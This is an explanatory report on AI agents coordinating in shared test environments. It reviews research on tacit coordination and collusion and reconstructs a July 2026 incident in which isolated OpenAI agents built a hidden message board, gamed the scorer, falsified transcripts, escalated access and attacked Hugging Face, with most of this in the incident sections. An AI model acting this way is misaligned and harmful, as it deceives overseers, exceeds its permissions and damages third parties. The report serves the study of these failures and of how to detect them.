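# Detecting and preventing coordination between AI agents in shared test environments

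## What coordination means when AI agents share a test environment

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, which carries out a task over many steps. Developers and outside evaluators test agents to find out what they can do and how they behave. They often run many agents at once on the same computing infrastructure, either because they want to watch the agents interact or because parallel testing is cheaper. Agents in this position may notice one another and start adjusting what they do to one another, which is what coordination means here. Some tests exist to measure it. In others it spoils the result, and it can do damage outside the test as well: in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company had intended to isolate found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI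 models and datasets, as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) recounts. (METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.)

### A small test, from launch to score

An evaluator might test whether an agent can fix a login page that lets in anyone who leaves the password field empty. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, includes a similar task.

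The evaluator starts the test with a harness, the software that gives agents their tasks and tools, records what they do and scores the result. The harness gives the agent an instruction, a copy of the website's code and tools for reading and editing files and running the code. The agent works inside a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep it away from other systems. It opens the login file, changes a line, tries the page, sees an error and tries again. A run is the whole attempt, from launch to end.

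Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act or answer. For the login bug, it might note that the password check skips empty fields. The transcript records the whole run: the agent's actions, their results and, where available, its reasoning. At the end, a scorer, which can be a program or another model, decides whether the run succeeded. It could submit an empty password and check that the site refuses it. This is safer than trusting the agent's closing message, as in Anthropic's example of an agent that reports a booked flight when the airline's database holds no reservation.

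Because a model's output varies from one run to the next, evaluators repeat each task. An agent that succeeds in 75% of runs has about a 42% chance of passing three out of three (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 0.42), provided the runs are independent. If the agent in the second run can find a login file that the agent in the first run repaired, the score no longer measures what one agent can do alone.

### Planned and accidental multi-agent tests

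Sometimes evaluators want agents to interact. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes "multi-agent" features that let a model delegate work to other agents and exchange messages with them. The company switches these features on for a fraction of its training and evaluation runs. Evaluators choose the channel in these tests, so they know where to look for the messages.

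In most of its runs, though, OpenAI wants the agents isolated, and each works in its own sandbox. Agents in separate sandboxes may still install software from the same package repository, log in with the same credentials, save files to the same storage or send traffic over the same network. OpenAI's agents shared a package repository called Artifactory, which did not separate its users' activity. According to METR, agents could therefore see what others were installing before any of them had tried to communicate.

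OpenAI found that unauthorised communication often began when one agent left a note or file in an outside system, usually as a memory aid for itself. Another agent then came across it and realised that the service could carry messages. OpenAI illustrates this with an invented web address on a shared index page. The address contains an agent's number, its answer to question 12 and a request for the answer to question 19. Agents can communicate this way without a messaging tool, as long as they can all read and add to the same list.

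A set of parallel runs is a multi-agent test whenever one agent's actions can affect another agent's inputs, even if nobody planned it. The effect can be unintended, as when one run overloads a service and causes others to fail. An evaluator who reads transcripts one at a time does not compare any pairs of agents, and the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of agents. Among *n* agents there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 pairs for 10 agents and 719,400 for 1,200.

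### Coordination, collusion and their tacit forms

Coordination means that agents adjust their actions to one another's. They can do this with or without exchanging messages, and it can be helpful or harmful. Two coding agents coordinate when one writes the login page and leaves the tests to the other.

Unsanctioned coordination is coordination that the evaluators did not intend or permit, whatever its aim. If an agent in the login test saves its repair to shared storage so that other runs can use it, the coordination is unsanctioned even if the repair is correct and sharing it does no harm.

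Collusion is coordination by some agents to serve their own ends at the expense of the assigned task or other parties. An agent that writes code and an agent that reviews it would be colluding if the reviewer let flawed code through so that both scored well.

Tacit coordination is coordination without messages. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) introduces the idea with the textbook example, a game in which two players who cannot talk each pick a number from 1 to 100 and win only if they match. Only 100 of the 10,000 possible pairs win, yet people often succeed because they pick numbers that stand out, such as 1, 50 or 100. Game theorists call such an option a focal point or Schelling point, after the economist Thomas Schelling.

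Coordination can be both tacit and collusive. In 2017, German petrol stations began to widely adopt pricing algorithms that took competitors' behaviour into account. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) cite research that found margins 28% higher after adoption where two stations competed. They take this as strong evidence that the algorithms had adapted to collude at drivers' expense.

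Researchers define collusion differently. Hammond and colleagues apply the term to any unwanted cooperation between AI systems, even when the agents have no conflict of interest. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) uses a definition from economics, which requires the parties to break a rule together and gain by it while someone else loses out. Agents that swap harmless tips during an isolated test would be colluding under the first definition but arguably not under the second. The term "unsanctioned coordination" covers them under either definition.

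### Why copies of one model act alike without contact

Two agents can do the same unusual thing without having communicated. Hammond and colleagues point out that correlated decisions require information to reach both decision-makers, but that this information can come from a common cause. Copies of one model have a strong common cause because they run on the same weights (the numbers that training fixed), often with the same instructions.

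In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 language models twelve open questions, such as to name any city in the world. Each question had three versions, and each model answered each version 50 times, with no memory shared between queries. One version asked only for a valid answer, another offered a reward for giving the same answer as another player, and the third offered a reward for giving a different one. The researchers then computed the agreement rate, which is the chance that two randomly drawn answers are the same. If half of a model's answers were Paris and half Tokyo, its agreement rate would be about 50%.

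| Version | Copies of one model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Any valid answer | 58% | 14% |
| Reward for matching | 72% | 31% |
| Reward for differing | 27% | 4% |

The 58% reflects only similarity, since that version gave the models no reason to match. Even pairs of different models agreed 36% of the time. The rise to 72% is tacit coordination, and some of the shifts behind it were large. When asked for any positive number, the models chose the number 1 in 5.8% of cases, but in 78.8% when matching was rewarded. The last row suggests that instructing copies to differ may not keep them apart, since one model, Gemma 3 27B, still agreed with itself 93% of the time when the reward was for differing.

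Language models can also make the same mistakes without copying each other, so a shared error is much weaker evidence of copying than it would be in two students' exams. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on one leaderboard's data, when two different models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that on rough numerical estimates, the errors in two independent answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906 (1 would be a perfect correlation), compared with 0.591 for answers from different models. Subtracting the average error for each question and run reduced the correlation between answers from the same model to almost zero (between −0.010 and +0.032), as expected for answers produced separately.

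That subtraction suggests a check for shared test environments. An evaluator can measure how alike the same copies are when they run in real isolation, then test whether they are more alike when they share a service. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) applies a related idea to groups of ten agents that each propose a number, round after round, until the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot see one another's guesses, but they all get the same feedback, "too high" or "too low", and may well move together for that reason alone. Riedl therefore shifted the agents' records in time against one another, which keeps each agent's habits but breaks any alignment between agents, and tested whether the real data had more structure than the shifted data. With plain instructions, the groups showed little coordinated alignment. When each agent had a persona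 and an instruction to think about what the others might do, their contributions began to complement each other. The method needs many rounds of comparable numbers, which a set of coding runs will rarely provide.

An agent's use of information that it could have got only from another agent is stronger proof of contact. Tan, Olhava and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *More than Independent*. Copies of one model took the same four-question quiz, and each had private notes with the answers to two of the questions. The answers were random numbers, so no copy could know them from training. The copies could also read and edit a wiki with no search function and no list of pages, so a copy could open a page only by typing its exact title. The instructions banned sharing answers and using other people's, and did not mention that the other participants were copies. The researchers counted how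 often a copy that lacked an answer read it on a page where another copy had written it, and then got the question right. Averaged over five models, this happened in 17% of possible cases with 2 copies and 56% with 128.

Here the copies could find each other's pages because they made similar choices. Two copies of Gemma 3 27B, each choosing a page title on its own, picked the same one 64% of the time. Adding copies raises the chance of contact. If each copy that knows the answer has a 10% chance of posting it where a given reader will look, the chance that at least one of eight will do so is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. Calculations like this, based only on how models behaved in pairs, predicted the results for groups of up to 16 copies with a median error of 2 percentage points. In larger groups, most models shared more than predicted, partly because copies had begun to react to what they found on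 the wiki. When the researchers planted a page from a 64-copy game in two-copy games, the share of Gemma copies that posted their own answer after reading a page rose from 20% to 63%. The copies' common origin therefore doesn't fully explain how they behaved in the larger groups.

### Telling useful cooperation from harmful collusion

The same act can be good teamwork in one test and cheating in another, which Idowu and colleagues call the boundary problem. OpenAI does not treat communication between agents as a fault in itself, since it trains and sells systems whose agents work together.

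In the wiki experiment, copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 never shared answers when the instructions banned it. Without the ban, they settled on one page title, posted everything in their notes and shared answers in 55% of possible cases. It would be odd to call that misconduct, because nobody had told them to work alone. Gemma 3 27B shared answers in 73% of cases despite the ban, which is much harder to excuse. An evaluator who never states the rule cannot tell these two models apart, and in both cases the scores would no longer measure individual ability.

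Blame is also hard to assign. In the wiki game, one copy posts an answer and another uses it, and neither could have changed a score by breaking the ban alone. Idowu and colleagues also warn that agents penalized in training for every form of coordination may stop cooperating where people want them to.

### Four places to look for evidence

Reviewers who read runs one at a time may miss coordination between agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's call for research proposals, *Multi-Agent Oversight and Control*, describes collusion as a phenomenon of whole populations of agents that oversight built for single agents may fail to catch.

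Messages are the most direct evidence of coordination, since they can show who passed what to whom. But the investigator has to find the channel first, and it may be something nobody thought of as a channel, such as a list of file names in a service. Agents can also hide a message inside ordinary-looking text, which is called steganography.

Actions include the files that agents open, the requests they send and the timing of both. They leave traces even when coordination is tacit. But agents with a common origin can act alike without coordinating, and this is easier to mistake for coordination in actions than in other kinds of evidence. Actions are therefore weak evidence of coordination unless they are compared with actions from isolated runs.

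Written reasoning can show why an agent did something, for instance that it opened a file hoping to find another agent's notes, but it can also mislead. When Ballestero and colleagues told some models that the other player was an identical copy, the models wrote about that player quite differently, but their answers changed very little. Aharon and colleagues saw the model GPT-oss-120B write increasingly elaborate justifications and then take the first option on a shuffled list. Agents may also tamper with the record. METR found falsified entries in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated from July 2026.

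Internal activations are the numbers a model computes while it processes text. Researchers can train a simple classifier to look for patterns in them that correlate with collusion, which might work even when the messages and the reasoning look innocent. This requires access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators don't have if they can only send the model text and read its replies.

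## How 1,200 isolated OpenAI agents came to work together in July 2026

Records of the agents' messages, actions and written reasoning in OpenAI's July 2026 tests make it possible to trace their coordination almost hour by hour. Most of this account comes from METR, whose investigators worked from a copy of the agents' main message board and about 1,300 transcripts.

### A benchmark with unsolvable tasks

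The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) that measures whether AI can turn a security flaw into a working attack. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) contains 898 tasks built from real flaws in everyday programs, the Linux kernel and the engine that runs JavaScript in Chromium-based browsers. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw and an input that triggers it. To prove its attack works, the agent must retrieve a flag, a secret string that it cannot reach legitimately.

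To pass a task in the published benchmark, an agent must get the right flag by using the flaw named in the task. A second AI agent reads the transcript and judges whether the attack did this or took a shortcut, such as a different flaw that was easier to exploit. The tasks are hard even for strong models. The best performer Wang and colleagues tested, Claude Mythos Preview, solved 157 of them within a two-hour limit.

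Some of the tasks have no solution. A flaw that crashes a program does not always let an attacker take control of it, and it can be hard to tell which flaws do. According to METR, the benchmark's developers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the intended flaw. OpenAI found in its own records that none of its models had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. This figure may be lower because OpenAI's version of the scorer checked only the flag, so an agent that got in through a different flaw would still have passed.

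The 198 tasks that no model had ever solved made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. If every task had been equally likely to come up, the share would have been about 22%. Each of these tasks was roughly 47 times as likely to appear on the board as any other task (0.93/198 divided by 0.07/700). Some of this gap may exist because an agent's run ends when it solves its task and submits the answer, so agents with impossible tasks have longer to find the board.

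Time seems to have mattered. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company gave its agents different amounts of reasoning, sometimes far more than its products allow, to measure the most they could do. The more reasoning effort the agents used, the more likely they were to take part in the board. OpenAI also says its models rarely gave up on a task and often turned to more out-of-bounds methods as they went on.

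Neither finding comes from an experiment designed to isolate causes. A cleaner test would give the same agents only solvable tasks, or an accepted way to report that a task cannot be done. In July, they had no accepted way to report this. They were instructed to use only the named flaw and warned that any other approach would fail, so an agent with an impossible task had no permitted way to succeed.

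### From a shared package service to a request for help

OpenAI approved the restart of its cyber tests on 7 July and launched at least tens of thousands of agents, many of which ran for several days. The agents worked in separate sandboxes but could all install software from Artifactory, the shared package repository. Because their tasks involved flaws in existing software, agents that got stuck often thought of downloading a different version of the program or looking for attack instructions online. Both ideas led them to Artifactory, where they could see what other agents were fetching.

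The agents had no old messages to find, because OpenAI had switched to a fresh copy of Artifactory on 6 July after an outage, which erased what agents in earlier runs had written there. However, the model behind most of the July activity had already used improvised channels during its training.

By 17:00 UTC on 8 July, some agents were exchanging messages through one part of Artifactory. About five hours later, another agent, which called itself PHASEONE10841 after its task, set up what became the main board, unaware of the earlier messages. The rest of the program threw away the output of the flaw this agent had to exploit, so the agent concluded that no attack could work. Hours earlier, it had discovered that it could create folders in Artifactory, and it had been testing whether this would help it cheat. It then realised that other agents could read the folder names, so it created a folder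 and used the name to report that its flaw had "no consumer" and to ask for ideas.

An agent can start a communication channel without looking for partners. PHASEONE10841 spent hours creating folders before it thought of using them to communicate. OpenAI saw something similar in training, where some channels grew out of an agent's notes to itself or its tests of a shared system.

The request for help was so terse that a person would have struggled to understand it, yet other agents replied in the same format almost at once. METR suggests that the agents could fill in the missing context because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. Similarly, in the wiki experiment by Tan and colleagues, copies found each other's pages by choosing the same titles. The agents also came to start every message with the letters "zz", which kept messages at the top because their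 tool listed names in reverse alphabetical order.

Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, not counting files. Only 23 more agents joined in the next three hours, bringing the totals to 76 agents and 1,953 messages. Much of the later growth came from new sets of agents that OpenAI launched on 10 and 11 July. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files.

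PHASEONE10841's reasoning shows that it thought many agents had discovered messaging at the same moment. It did not realise that it had started the messaging on its own board. Agents did invent the idea more than once, however. Besides the earlier board, METR found agents communicating in other parts of Artifactory, on an outside service and through datasets on Hugging Face, though these channels carried only a small minority of the messages. If only the main board had been closed, agents would probably have moved the conversation elsewhere.

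In the first hours, most messages were about finding valid solutions. For example, one agent asked another for an attack it had mentioned, and the second replied that it was working on a different program but could review the first agent's code. This was already unsanctioned coordination, since OpenAI wanted to know what each agent could do alone, but the agents were not yet trying to deceive anyone. By 10 July, most messages were about ways to trick the scorer.

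### A working cheat and an imaginary check

According to METR, the agents found a way to get the right flag for every task less than four hours after the board started. Within an hour of the board's first message, agent c03220 suggested that they could calculate the flags from public information about the benchmark. Another agent later extracted a real flag from its target program and confirmed that it matched the calculated one.

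At that point any agent could have submitted its calculated flag for a perfect score. But agents on the board had read the ExploitGym paper, which says that capturing the flag is necessary but not sufficient, and they expected a model to read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. This was a reasonable inference from the paper, but OpenAI's version of the benchmark had no such check. OpenAI calls the result a "failed metagame", meaning that the agents reasoned at length about how to satisfy a scorer without improving their scores.

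The agents had little chance of correcting the mistake. A run normally ends when the agent submits its answer, so an agent that passed with a calculated flag could not tell the others afterward.

Agents assumed that the scorer would look for the first place where the flag appeared in a transcript. Agents on the board therefore called an agent "poisoned" once it had seen its calculated flag, because even a convincing attack later in the run would come too late. They sometimes warned newcomers not to look at the flag for their task. Poisoned agents had a particular reason to change the record of what they had done, and at least 20% of all agents in METR's transcripts showed a clear interest in tampering with their own records. Some falsified the recorded results of new actions, but by 13 July METR had seen no case in which an agent rewrote the official record of earlier actions.

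The agents' mistaken belief about how OpenAI scored them turned a cheat that took a few hours to find into a project of several days. If they had known how the scoring worked, many would probably have submitted their flags and stopped. The attack on Hugging Face might then not have happened, but OpenAI could have been left with false passes that looked like a jump in hacking ability.

### A coordinator with a larger budget

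About ten hours after the board began, a new agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger remaining budget, so it could work for longer. METR calls it PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI redacted part of its name. PHASEONE[big] asked PHASEONE10841 for its notes, and PHASEONE10841 compressed them into a file and posted it in pieces. The new agent could then continue the research without repeating it. If the agents had been isolated, then after PHASEONE10841's run ended, no other agent could have used what it had learned.

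PHASEONE[big] became the board's most important early coordinator. Its reasoning shows that it wanted to delegate instead of doing everything itself, and that it saw "too many duplicate efforts" among the agents already at work. It sent hundreds of assignments, most of them serving one of three plans:

- replace the target programs with modified versions that agents could exploit through the intended flaw;
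- alter transcripts and logs so that a cheat would look like a proper solution;
- tamper with the scoring process itself.

Agents that accepted an assignment often split it up and passed parts on. METR drew 30 agents at random and found that 9 had at some point received work that traced back to PHASEONE[big]. Because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 49%. METR estimates that PHASEONE[big] sent close to 20% of all assignments on 9 July, but only around 5% by 11 July, when other coordinators had become more active. The board therefore had influential agents but no single agent in charge, and agents other than PHASEONE[big] later led the attack on Hugging Face.

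One example of the division of labour was the effort to find out how the scorer worked. An agent called 49903 proposed that agents near the end of their runs leave behind a script that would post a report to the board once the scorer began to check the answer. Several agents tried this on 9 July. A few of the reports came from the real scorer, but they showed little more than that something had read the flag.

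Interest then faded until PHASEONE[big] made the project a priority. It put a series of agents in charge and told them to recruit others that had little budget left. Many attempts failed on 10 July. Early on 11 July the recruiters found an agent called URI23816B, and other agents sent it files and corrections for its script. After URI23816B submitted its answer, the script sent back the beginning of the command that started the scorer. Later agents used this text to aim their own scripts more precisely.

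A lone agent, however capable, could hardly have learned this, because its run ended before the information existed. METR believes the group reached several milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. It also acknowledges that it cannot tell how much of the coordination advanced the agents' goals and how much distracted them, and it found no sign that they had a general way past the scorer by 13 July.

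### Mailboxes, vetoes and signatures

As the board grew, its users ran into problems common in large shared workspaces and invented conventions to deal with them. METR counted the messages that used each convention with automatic text-matching rules, so the numbers are approximate. One message can fall into several rows.

| Convention | Problem | Messages by 13 July |
|---|---|---|
| Messages addressed to or from a named agent | Everyone posts to one public list | 24,778 |
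| Mailboxes | The main list becomes too long to read | 19,504 |
| Holds, vetoes, claims and similar notices | Agents disrupt one another's work | 3,810 |
| Signed messages | Anyone can post under any name | 429 |

A mailbox was a folder where other agents could leave messages for its owner. One agent created the first known mailbox on the evening of 9 July, but nobody used it. About five hours later a second agent, apparently unaware of the first, had the same idea because the main list had become too crowded. Within minutes it tried to reply to another agent's mailbox, but that agent did not have one yet. The practice spread later as agents saw mailboxes and copied them. One copy eventually held 124 entries.

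Agents used holds and vetoes to manage shared files and risky plans. An agent could claim ownership of a file, ask others to hold off, or announce a plan and invite objections. In one team, only an agent that METR calls B had permission to write to one shared location. When B's file disappeared and B did not respond, its teammate D tested a backup copy and looked up how long another teammate had waited in a similar case. D then announced a countdown and uploaded the backup when nobody objected. B later returned, thanked D for taking over, and said it would hold off writing and monitor the target program.

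Another agent used the system less carefully. It announced a riskier plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when none replied in that time.

Agents adopted cryptographic signatures last, after one reported on the morning of 13 July that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and triggered an unwanted action. A signature lets a reader check that a message came from the holder of a particular key. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys and sent the 429 signed messages. A signature only helps if the recipient checks it, and METR found at least one agent that acted on a signed message without checking.

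### Risking a run for the group

Some of the board's experiments could destroy the run of the agent that carried them out. To test the plan for replacing target programs, for instance, an agent had to take down its own target with no guarantee that the modified copy would load in its place. If the copy didn't load, the agent could not get the original back and would almost certainly fail its task. In one case the agent giving permission told the volunteer to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath".

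Recruiters sometimes pressured other agents. An agent, KAM1196A, had promised to take down its target but then tried to postpone the experiment by two hours. Another agent told KAM1196A that it was already poisoned and had nothing to lose, that the result could save "hundreds", and that it should honour its commitment. In its reasoning, KAM1196A weighed its remaining budget against fairness and the value of the information to others, and decided to keep its promise. METR did not confirm whether the experiment took place.

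METR describes this behaviour as peer altruism, and it is striking that agents reasoned this way at all. But many of the volunteers believed they were giving up very little. Some had almost no budget left, and others thought they were poisoned and could no longer pass. One agent with a very large remaining budget hesitated to end its run for an experiment, then concluded: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." In fact, OpenAI's scorer would have accepted an answer that a poisoned agent already had. The false belief about the scorer gave agents a reason to run dangerous experiments and made some of them willing to volunteer.

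Agents that saw a real chance of passing could be more cautious. Agent 49903, which had invented the scripts for reporting on the scorer, prepared an ambitious one. Minutes before submitting, it deleted the script because it decided the small benefit did not justify the risk of spoiling its own result.

Agents commonly helped each other in less demanding ways, such as sharing discoveries that did nothing for their own tasks. METR did not notice agents trying to benefit from the others' work while contributing nothing of general use. Explicit trades, in which one agent helped another in return for the same favour, were a very small part of the traffic.

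### Where the coordination broke down

The agents were far from well organised. Their containers (the closed environments in which they ran commands) sometimes crashed and restarted from an earlier state, and the agents hoped to trigger such restarts on purpose. Agent 62370 urged agent 53927 to try a method that might do this. Agent 53927 announced the test, and the others never heard from it again. Its transcript ends right after the test. Over the next ten minutes the others grew more worried, and they eventually warned everyone not to repeat the test.

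A similar episode occurred that evening, when seven agents stopped within five minutes. Another agent told volunteers to abandon an experiment because the agents running it had gone silent. METR did not confirm that the experiment had stopped them, but no more than four agents stopped in any other five-minute period in the surrounding 16 hours.

False information also spread on the board. Early users of the scorer scripts set them off by accident and apologised for the confusion. Agents repeatedly claimed, on very little evidence, to have found a pattern in the restarts. One noticed the gap between two large waves, predicted another at the same interval, and persuaded URI23816B and others to hurry their plans. The wave did not come when predicted. Other agents corrected some of these claims. Once enough counterexamples had arrived, they dropped an early theory that memory shortages caused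 the restarts.

Conflicts over shared resources were harder to settle, because the board had no way to enforce its rules. One agent found that somebody had overwritten its files despite a hold, so a job it had scheduled might run the wrong code. OpenAI quotes a complaint about another agent whose programs wrote to a shared dataset so often that they blocked everyone else's queue. That agent had ignored requests to pause.

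### Why about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face

The attack grew out of the search for information about the scorer. On the morning of 9 July, PHASEONE10841 noticed that Hugging Face hosted a restricted dataset of transcripts from a similar benchmark, and asked whether anyone had credentials for the site. The next day another agent, 38148c, found credentials that users had left exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. By then agents had got past the limits on their network access.

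In the early hours of 11 July, the same agent got a Hugging Face server to disclose private files. A second agent reproduced the method and posted it for everyone. The share of agents on the board involved in the attack then rose from about 20% to over 90%. That afternoon, an agent called JAN183411 ran its own commands on Hugging Face's servers and became one of the attack's main coordinators. Agents took on specialised "lanes", and by this time about 60% of the board's messages and files concerned the attack. OpenAI reports that its agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

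The attack weakened at about 01:30 on 12 July, when many runs stopped at once, including those of all the leading coordinators. METR could not establish why.

To find out why agents joined, METR had an AI model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, around 8–9 a.m. UTC on 11 July, and label each agent's reasons. An agent could have several reasons, and METR did not have time to check the labels in detail.

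| Reason found in the transcript | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, its code or direct access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or transcripts from a private dataset | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Restarting the target program | 25 |
| Helping peers or strengthening the group | 21 |

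Limited to one main motive per agent, the model classified around 60% of the agents as trying to understand the scorer and roughly 30% as trying to find solutions or transcripts. So stealing answers was a secondary aim for most of these agents, many of which were already sure that their task had no legitimate solution.

Only a quarter of the agents mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, so orders from coordinators explain little of the rush. Most seem to have read about the breakthrough and decided for themselves that it was worth pursuing. Few mentioned helping peers, which is harder to reconcile with METR's view that a general inclination to help one another was an important reason for joining. The agents may have taken cooperation for granted and not written it down, or the inclination to help may have mattered more in the experiments where agents risked themselves than in the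 decision to join.

Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them. Some thought that part of the scorer, or their target programs, might run on Hugging Face's servers. PHASEONE[big] knew this was unlikely but sent agents to look for a connection anyway. They found none, and PHASEONE[big] appeared to lose interest. JAN183411 reasoned more loosely that other agents' logs might contain something new, and that it had a large budget to help the others.

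METR found that the agents often wrote that the attack on Hugging Face went beyond their assigned task, and it saw no case in which an agent concluded that the attack was an intended part of the test. One agent noted that the attack was out of scope, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." It was responding to an impossible task and to its peers' participation, two pressures that an agent working alone on a solvable task would not have faced.

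Messages from other agents could also push a hesitant agent to proceed. OpenAI describes one agent that sought to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but paused, reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. OpenAI cites this as an example of how agents could be led into unintended behaviour because they did not consistently distrust goals from their peers.

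Agents occasionally used the board to restrain each other. One agent with access to an email account considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for the data. Unsure whether this was appropriate, it asked the others to consent or object. Agent 38148c, which had found the credentials and made the first breakthrough against Hugging Face, vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and the first agent obeyed. Another agent considered the attack malicious and refused to join. A third kept using stolen credentials but decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines.

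These were exceptions, and METR concludes that ethical concerns rarely limited what the agents did. It searched all the transcripts and found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none did so. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to reach anyone but did not look for one. One agent that found a private key in some logs called for urgent containment, but it posted the call on the message board.

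## How OpenAI missed the coordination, found it and changed its testing

OpenAI staff saw agents messaging one another at least twice before the attack on Hugging Face, the first time more than six weeks earlier, but did not stop the tests either time. The company discovered its agents' part in the attack on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, while following up an alert about something else. The main source for these missed warnings is OpenAI's own technical report, because METR did not examine how the company detected or handled the incident.

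### Warnings in May, June and July

The first messages appeared during training. On 12 May an agent needed a protein database file it could not reach. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file and left a note in Artifactory, the shared package repository: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" From the next day, other agents found such notes and added their own. They could do this without breaking into anything because OpenAI had given them all the same login.

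Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using this early message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access. By then agents had exploited a flaw in Artifactory to reach outside sites, partly by using information from the board. The agents continued to exchange messages after the team noticed. OpenAI does not name the team or explain how the team interpreted what it saw, so it is unclear whether anyone else heard about it.

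On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to see which ones respond. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that the agents were also using Artifactory as a message board and as a stepping stone to other systems. The on-call staff still advised that the evaluation did not have to stop. OpenAI does not give their reasons, but ExploitGym is a hacking test, and signs of hacking may have looked normal to them. On the evening of 26 June, the agents had already obtained administrator rights on Artifactory, but responders did not discover this until 5 July.

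OpenAI discovered the coordination because the agents' heavy traffic knocked out Artifactory late on 4 July. An alert followed the next day, and responders found an unauthorised account, unauthorised repositories and plugins that let the agents run commands on the service. They took Artifactory offline and brought up a rebuilt copy early on 6 July. The rebuild removed the shared login from new runs, blocked the flaw behind the administrator access and limited the requests that agents could send.

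These repairs dealt with a break-in, but the agents could still communicate without one by posting messages as folder names. As METR explains, this took only the minimal permissions needed to install packages. Responders had identified the message board on 27 June, but according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident detection and response were not aware of it at this point, or of how much the communication between agents mattered. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the public internet just after midnight.

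### An alert about a different attack

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer to find out whether the intruder had reached any OpenAI data. OpenAI had not yet connected the break-in with its own agents.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a security tool flagged unusual activity involving Artifactory's access roles. By then, agents were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure in a separate effort that had not contributed to the Hugging Face attack. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as access keys, took full control of a host machine and created a new administrator account.

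OpenAI discovered the link to Hugging Face on 20 July, when it found Hugging Face credentials in files that agents had saved on an outside storage platform. It told Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to the attack. Hugging Face had also found OpenAI's Artifactory address and the same storage account during its investigation. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

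OpenAI might have taken much longer to make the connection if the agents had stopped after Hugging Face. It reports no internal alert between 7 and 19 July, although on 10 July agents posted working Hugging Face credentials to the message board, which nobody was reading.

### How METR and Redwood reconstructed the coordination

Two METR researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits in July and August. They first had to separate the agents' messages from everything else in Artifactory. The part that held the main board contained about 20 million files and folders. Roughly 1.2 million of these had names beginning with the agents' "zz" prefix, and most of those were fragments of files that agents had split up to post. They identified about 6,000 files and 63,000 other messages. They and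 an OpenAI researcher also checked the other 18.8 million entries and found nothing that looked like deliberate communication, though most of those entries related to cheating on cyber tasks.

The board showed what agents had posted, but the investigators needed transcripts to learn which agents had read a message and what those agents did next. On the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. A sample chosen this way would make hacking look more common among the board's users than it was. For the third visit, OpenAI searched for every ExploitGym transcript from the period that mentioned the board's location followed by "zz", and found 1,196. The two sets overlap and together contain about 1,300 transcripts.

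To estimate how much was still missing, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and looked for the action by which an agent had posted each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset produced well over 95% of the board's activity. The transcripts contain a little over 90% of it, because crashes and early cut-offs removed parts of many runs. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI.

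Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), far too much for three people to read, so METR gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed sub-agents. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages and used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided for free.

The analysts made mistakes that METR did not notice for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported differences between two datasets that did not exist. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository, with a description that made the change look harmless. The analyst's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR asked a second analyst to review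 the case, and that analyst replied that the first may have been too harsh, since other agents on the board had approved the change.

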